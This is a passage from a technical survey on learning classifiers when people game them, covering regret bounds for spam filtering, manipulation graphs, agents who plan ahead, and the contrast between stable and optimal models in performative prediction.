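The learner can't estimate the gradient by comparing the loss at two nearby points, because each spammer arrives only once and faces only one filter. Flaxman and colleagues prove that the one-point estimate equals, on average, the gradient of a slightly smoothed loss, which replaces the value at each point with the average over a ball of radius δ around it. A smaller δ smooths the loss less but makes the estimates vary more.

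After each step, the provider moves the weights back into the allowed set if they have left it. The provider keeps them slightly inside the boundary so that the next random shift can't move them outside the set.

This would be awkward to carry out, because the provider has to publish a new, randomly shifted filter before every message, and every spammer has to study and respond to it.

### How many messages it takes

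Let θ be the share of messages that come from spammers. Leaving out constants, Dong and colleagues show that the expected Stackelberg regret over n rounds is at most about

√n + θ^(1/4) × √d × n^(3/4).

With no spammers, the regret grows as √n, the usual rate for a learner that sees the slope in every round. If spammers make up a constant share, it grows as √d × n^(3/4). If their share shrinks over time as n^(−γ), with γ between 0 and 1, the exponent of n is (3 − γ)/4. The provider needs to know only an upper limit on θ to set δ and the step size.

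The average regret per message tends to zero in all these cases, but at different speeds. Halving it takes 4 times as many messages at the √n rate, and 16 times as many when spammers make up a constant share. With constants set to 1, bringing the average down to ε takes about θd²/ε⁴ messages. For 100 features and an ε of 0.1, that is 50 million messages if half are spam and a million if 1% are, compared with about 100 without any spam.

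The factor √d holds for costs based on ordinary distance or on the sum of the changes to each feature. It grows when the cost of altering many features together is low. If the cost is the square of the largest single change, a spammer can alter all the other features by as much at no extra cost, and the factor becomes d^1.5.

Dong and colleagues mention that the provider could instead use an algorithm from Bubeck, Eldan and Lee (2016), in *Kernel-based methods for bandit convex optimization*. Its regret grows as d^9.5 × √n even if every sender is a spammer. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is less than √d × n^(3/4) only after d³⁶ messages, which is 10³⁶ messages for ten features.

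Bubeck and colleagues conjectured that a regret bound of d^1.5 × √n was possible, and Bakhtiari, Jamieson and colleagues (2026) proved it in *Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimization with d^(3/2)√n Regret*. Their theorem covers any sequence of bounded convex losses, so it applies to the spam problem whenever the conditions on costs hold. By the same rough comparison, which ignores logarithms, the new bound is better than the simpler method's after d⁴ messages, or 100 million for 100 features. But the full bound includes a factor of 100 times a logarithm, all raised to the fifth power, which at that point is more than 10¹⁷. For any realistic number of messages, the 2018 paper still gives the stronger guarantee, though the newer algorithm may perform far better than its bound.

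### Two questions left open

In the model, a spammer values every extra point of score, even if her message would get through anyway. This assumption fits lending when the score sets the size of the loan. A real spammer mostly cares whether her message arrives. For her, weights of 1 and 2 on a single feature give the same filter, since both let through every message with a positive feature. With such a yes/no payoff, she alters her message just enough to pass, or not at all if passing takes too much effort. A tiny change in the weights can then flip her decision and make the provider's loss jump. Counting mistakes instead of using the hinge or logistic loss creates similar jumps.

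Dong and colleagues point out that Hardt and colleagues could handle yes/no outcomes because they knew the manipulation costs, which had a separable form. Dong and colleagues ask whether a learner that doesn't know the costs could use a similar structure.

Their other question concerns spammers who don't respond perfectly. *Watch and Learn* allows for a buyer who makes small mistakes, but the 2018 theorems require exact best responses. The loss stays convex if a spammer always overshoots by the same amount, whatever the weights, because an exact spammer with different true features would report the same thing. But the loss could become non-convex if a spammer overreacts to some filters and ignores others, and Dong and colleagues ask whether any method can still give guarantees in that case.

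## Other assumptions about how people respond, and performative prediction

### People who only want to pass

Dong and colleagues left open how to learn when people care only about passing. Chen and colleagues study this case, with a learner whose loss is the number of mistakes. Anyone may game the classifier, including people who deserve to pass, but nobody can move their features more than a distance δ, which the learner knows. The loss can jump when the classifier changes slightly, so the learner can't find a good classifier by following the loss's slope.

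The learner could instead treat the reported features as given and run a standard online learning algorithm. Such algorithms keep external regret low. External regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed classifier on the same reports, whereas Stackelberg regret lets people respond afresh to the classifier in the comparison. Chen and colleagues prove that a learner cannot always keep both low. Their example has two classifiers, here called A and B, and four groups of senders:

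| Sender | Share | If the learner uses A | If the learner uses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 75% | alters her message slightly and passes | passes unaltered |
| Legitimate | 5% | passes unaltered | cannot pass |
| Spammer | 15% | passes unaltered | alters her message and passes |
| Spammer | 5% | alters her message and passes | alters her message and passes |

A lets all the spam through, so it makes mistakes on 20% of messages. B also lets all the spam through and wrongly blocks another 5% of messages, for a total of 25%, so A is the better choice. But B would have stopped all the spam that arrives while A is in use, because those spammers had no reason to prepare for B. B's error rate on all messages that arrive while A is in use is therefore only 5%. While B is in use, most legitimate senders leave their messages unaltered. A would have blocked those messages, and its error rate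 on all messages that arrive while B is in use is 90%.

B therefore looks better on the messages received, whichever classifier the learner uses. A learner with low external regret has to use B nearly all the time, and so makes about 5 more mistakes per 100 messages than it would with A. A learner that sticks to A has no Stackelberg regret, but its external regret grows by 15 per 100 messages.

Chen and colleagues designed an algorithm called Grinder to reduce Stackelberg regret directly. Someone who reports the features r must have started within δ of r, so under any other classifier she would have reported something within 2δ of r. If a classifier's dividing line is further than 2δ from r, all of these reports fall on the same side of it, and the learner knows whether that classifier would have made a mistake. The learner is uncertain only about classifiers with closer dividing lines.

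Grinder needs no model of costs beyond δ, and people don't have to choose their best response. It does need an oracle, a subroutine that supplies extra information about the unaltered data (Podimata 2025, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*). Grinder's regret depends on how finely the reports divide the space of classifiers, and in bad cases it can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

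### Manipulation graphs

Other researchers use a manipulation graph to describe which features people can present. Each node is a possible combination of features, and an arrow runs from one node to another if a person with the first combination can present herself as having the second. A loan applicant with two credit cards might be able to open a third before applying, but not eight more. If the classifier would reject her original combination and an arrow leads from it to one the classifier accepts, she switches to that one. Otherwise she keeps her original combination. The learner knows the graph but sees only the features she ends up presenting.

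*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies a learner that competes with the best classifier in a finite set H. In each round the learner draws a classifier at random and reveals it before the applicant responds. The paper proves that the learner can keep its expected Stackelberg regret over T rounds to order √(T log|H|), which is also the best possible rate when nobody games the classifier. One earlier bound grew as T^(3/4). With a million applicants and 1,000 classifiers, ignoring constants, the new bound is about 2,600 extra mistakes and the earlier one about 67,000.

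A learner in this setting can find out people's true features by accepting everyone, because nobody then has a reason to move. It can then use the graph to work out how each classifier in H would have done. But it also accepts everyone it should have rejected.

Hutton and colleagues show how to balance the two when some classifier in H would make no mistakes. The learner keeps a list of classifiers it has not ruled out. It usually uses one of them, picked at random, but with a small probability of about √(log|H|/T) it accepts everyone and then removes every classifier that would have been wrong about this applicant. If 30% of the listed classifiers would be wrong, a random pick has a 30% chance of a mistake, but accepting the applicant would shorten the list by 30%. The learner can therefore learn a lot from an applicant who is likely to cause a mistake. The expected number of mistakes is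 again of order √(T log|H|).

The rule that accepts everyone need not belong to H. Hutton and colleagues prove that a learner restricted to H cannot match the new regret bound in general unless T is at least about |H|²/log|H|. They also cite earlier work showing that if the learner doesn't know the graph, its mistakes can grow in proportion to |H|. Dong and colleagues' provider doesn't need to know the graph, but their method requires smooth payoffs and has the slower T^(3/4) rate.

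In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study what happens when the learner keeps its current classifier secret and people respond to a weighted average of past ones. Suppose each classifier counts 0.9 times as much as the next one. When the learner finds a better classifier, people keep preparing for the old ones for about 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 rounds, and the learner can make a mistake in each round. Shao and colleagues prove that for some problems no deterministic learner can avoid multiplying its mistakes in this way.

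Secrecy can also make people's true features harder to infer. Someone who knows that the classifier rejects every combination of features within her reach has no reason to change hers. If she has to guess, she may change them anyway, perhaps to a combination that many different people can reach. The learner's mistakes can then grow in proportion to the number of starting points from which people can reach the same combination.

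These worst-case results assume that people learn every past classifier exactly. Podimata describes research showing that when the learner instead chooses a classifier only once, secrecy can either raise or lower the error rate.

### People who look ahead

A spammer who expects to send more messages might accept a worse result today to mislead the filter and get more spam through later. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) return to the 2018 model with such agents in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*. One of their examples is a tutoring school that prepares pupils for an exam year after year. They assume that the agent values a gain in the next round at γ times the same gain now, with γ below 1.

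They have the learner wait D rounds before using what it observes. If the agent's utility in each round is between 0 and 1, everything she could gain from D rounds onwards is worth at most γ^D/(1 − γ) to her today. With γ = 0.9 and D = 70, that is about 0.006. She won't give up more utility than that now to mislead the learner, so her response is close to her best one.

The learner still has to handle small errors. Haghtalab and colleagues require the manipulation cost to be strongly convex, as squared distance is, so that a response with nearly the highest utility is also close to the best response. They show that the gradient method Dong and colleagues used can tolerate the resulting errors in the loss.

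To create the delay, the learner runs D copies of the algorithm in turn. With 70 copies, the first handles rounds 1, 71, 141 and so on, and nothing it learns affects the filter until 70 rounds later. Each copy runs for T/D rounds and has regret of order √d × (T/D)^(3/4), so the total regret is of order D^(1/4) × √d × T^(3/4). The required delay is roughly 1/(1 − γ), up to logarithmic factors. Compared with agents who ignore the future, reaching a given average regret therefore takes about ten times as many rounds when γ is 0.9, and 100 times as many when γ is 0.99. The learner has to know γ to choose the delay.

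A patient enough follower can fake her preferences altogether. If the shopkeeper learns the true taste of the buyer who values x units at √x, he charges her 2 per unit and her utility is 0.125. Suppose she instead always buys as if she valued x units at x^0.8, a taste that *Watch and Learn* allows. The shopkeeper's best price is then 1.25, and she buys about 0.107 units. Her true utility rises to 0.193, and his profit falls from 0.063 to 0.027. He can't detect this from her purchases, because a buyer who really had that taste would make the same ones. Delay helps him only if she cares enough about the present to give up the pretence while he is still learning.

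Other followers make mistakes. Podimata describes work by Jagadeesan and colleagues showing that standard methods for strategic classification can fail when people don't respond exactly as the model assumes. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model in which each person responds to a slightly distorted version of the classifier, which smooths out the jumps in behaviour.

Mistakes can also make a follower easier to learn from. Someone who always picks the better of tea and coffee reveals which she prefers at today's prices, but not by how much. In the logit model, a common model of imperfect choice, the odds that a follower picks tea are e raised to the power of tea's utility minus coffee's. If she picks tea 73% of the time, tea is worth about one unit of utility more to her than coffee. The leader can learn this without changing any prices, but only if it knows how her mistakes depend on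 the difference in utility.

### Performative prediction

All these models describe how an individual chooses. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) instead model the population directly with a distribution map D, which gives the distribution of data D(θ) that results when the learner deploys a model with parameters θ. The map can include both gaming and real changes in outcomes. If a bank charges an applicant a high interest rate because it expects her to default, the higher payments may make her more likely to default. Dong and colleagues' model excludes such changes.

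Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk of a model as its average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ is the loss and Z is a person's features and outcome. A performative optimum is a model with the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model θ* has the lowest average loss on D(θ*), the data that it brings about itself, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged.

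Their example of the difference is a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. A feature X is either 1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the coin. If μ is 0.2 and ε is 0.1, a learner that starts with θ = 0 and keeps retraining gets 0.2, then 0.22, then 0.222, and approaches μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.222. When X is 1, this stable model predicts heads with a probability of 72.2%, and the coin lands heads 72.2% of the time.

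The performative optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25. It predicts 75%, while the true probability is 72.5%. Its average squared error is still lower than at the stable point (0.2000 versus 0.2006) because the prediction makes the coin more predictable. Retraining cannot find the optimum because each round fits the model to existing data without accounting for the model's effect on the coin.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if three conditions hold:

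- The data change slowly with the model. If two models are a distance t apart, turning one's data distribution into the other's requires moving the data points by at most εt on average.
- The loss is strongly convex, with a curvature of at least m in θ.
- The slope of the loss changes at a rate of at most L as either the model or the data change, and ε is less than m/L.

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εL/m. Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing. For example, suppose a learner predicts a number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest data then makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable model exists.

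They tested retraining on credit records of 18,357 people from a public dataset. A logistic regression predicted who would default from ten features, and the simulated applicants could change three of them: the number of open credit lines, how much of their available credit they used, and the number of real estate loans. The changes had a quadratic cost, so each applicant shifted each of these features by ε times its weight in the model, in the direction that lowered her predicted risk, without changing her chance of repaying.

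Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and diverged for large ones. A slower version, with only one gradient step per round, also converged for small ε, even though none of the values met the condition in its theorem. The theorems' conditions may therefore be stricter than necessary. But the experiment provides little evidence about real borrowers, because Perdomo and colleagues chose the rule for how applicants responded.

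### The best model and the stable model

Perdomo and colleagues show that strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. They cite Hardt and colleagues but not the 2018 paper by Dong and colleagues. The performative optimum is defined as the classifier with the lowest loss after people respond. So if people come from a fixed population, a learner whose average Stackelberg regret tends to zero does as well in the long run as the performative optimum. Retraining is meant to reach a stable model, which may have a higher loss.

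The two approaches also differ in their assumptions. Dong and colleagues assume that manipulation costs take a particular form, but they let each spammer have her own costs and allow any sequence of senders that doesn't depend on the provider's choices. Perdomo and colleagues don't assume a cost function, but they require that deploying the same model twice produce the same distribution, and their guarantee for retraining requires that distribution to change slowly with the model. It can change slowly even when people only want to pass. Each person's response jumps at some point, but in a large population with varied features, a small change in the classifier may affect only a few people.

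Perdomo and colleagues show that every stable model is within a distance proportional to ε of every performative optimum, provided their conditions for retraining hold and the loss doesn't change too quickly with the data. Finding the optimum itself is harder because performative risk can be non-convex even if the loss is strongly convex and the data change slowly with the model. Dong and colleagues' conditions on costs rule out non-convexity in the spam problem, so their provider can search for the optimum.

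Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that a learner can reach stability without any assumption about the distribution map. The learner needs only a bounded loss and a deterministic algorithm whose external regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. After T rounds, the learner has produced T models, and it picks one at random each time it deploys. On the data this mixture produces, no single model's average loss is lower than the mixture's by more than the external regret divided by T.

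The proof is short because external regret already compares the learner's models with a fixed alternative on the data those models produced. The rest of the proof shows that the random differences between the observed data and the underlying distributions average out. Randomizing is necessary because a single stable model may not exist, as in the example where retraining alternates between 0 and 1. If the learner in that example retrains on all past data instead of only the latest, its predictions approach ½, which is also the performative optimum.

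Stable solutions aren't always this good. In Chen and colleagues' example, B has fewer errors than A on the messages received under either classifier, so always using B is the only stable choice, even if the learner can randomize. Every algorithm covered by the 2026 theorem therefore ends up using B almost all the time, with an error rate of 25% instead of 20%. Farina and Perdomo note that in the worst case a stable solution can have the highest possible performative risk, and they ask what kinds of distribution map would make stable models optimal.

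The gap can also be large in Dong and colleagues' model. In the earlier example of a spammer with a true feature of −2 and a legitimate sender with a feature of 0.5, the best weight was 1.25. If each message is equally likely to come from either sender, the only stable weight is 2. The losses on the two senders then add up to 1, compared with 0.44 at the best weight. If the provider uses any other weight, 2 would have had a lower average loss on the messages it receives. A provider that updates its filter by ordinary gradient descent, treating reports as fixed, will therefore drift towards 2, whereas Dong and colleagues' bandit method moves towards 1.25.
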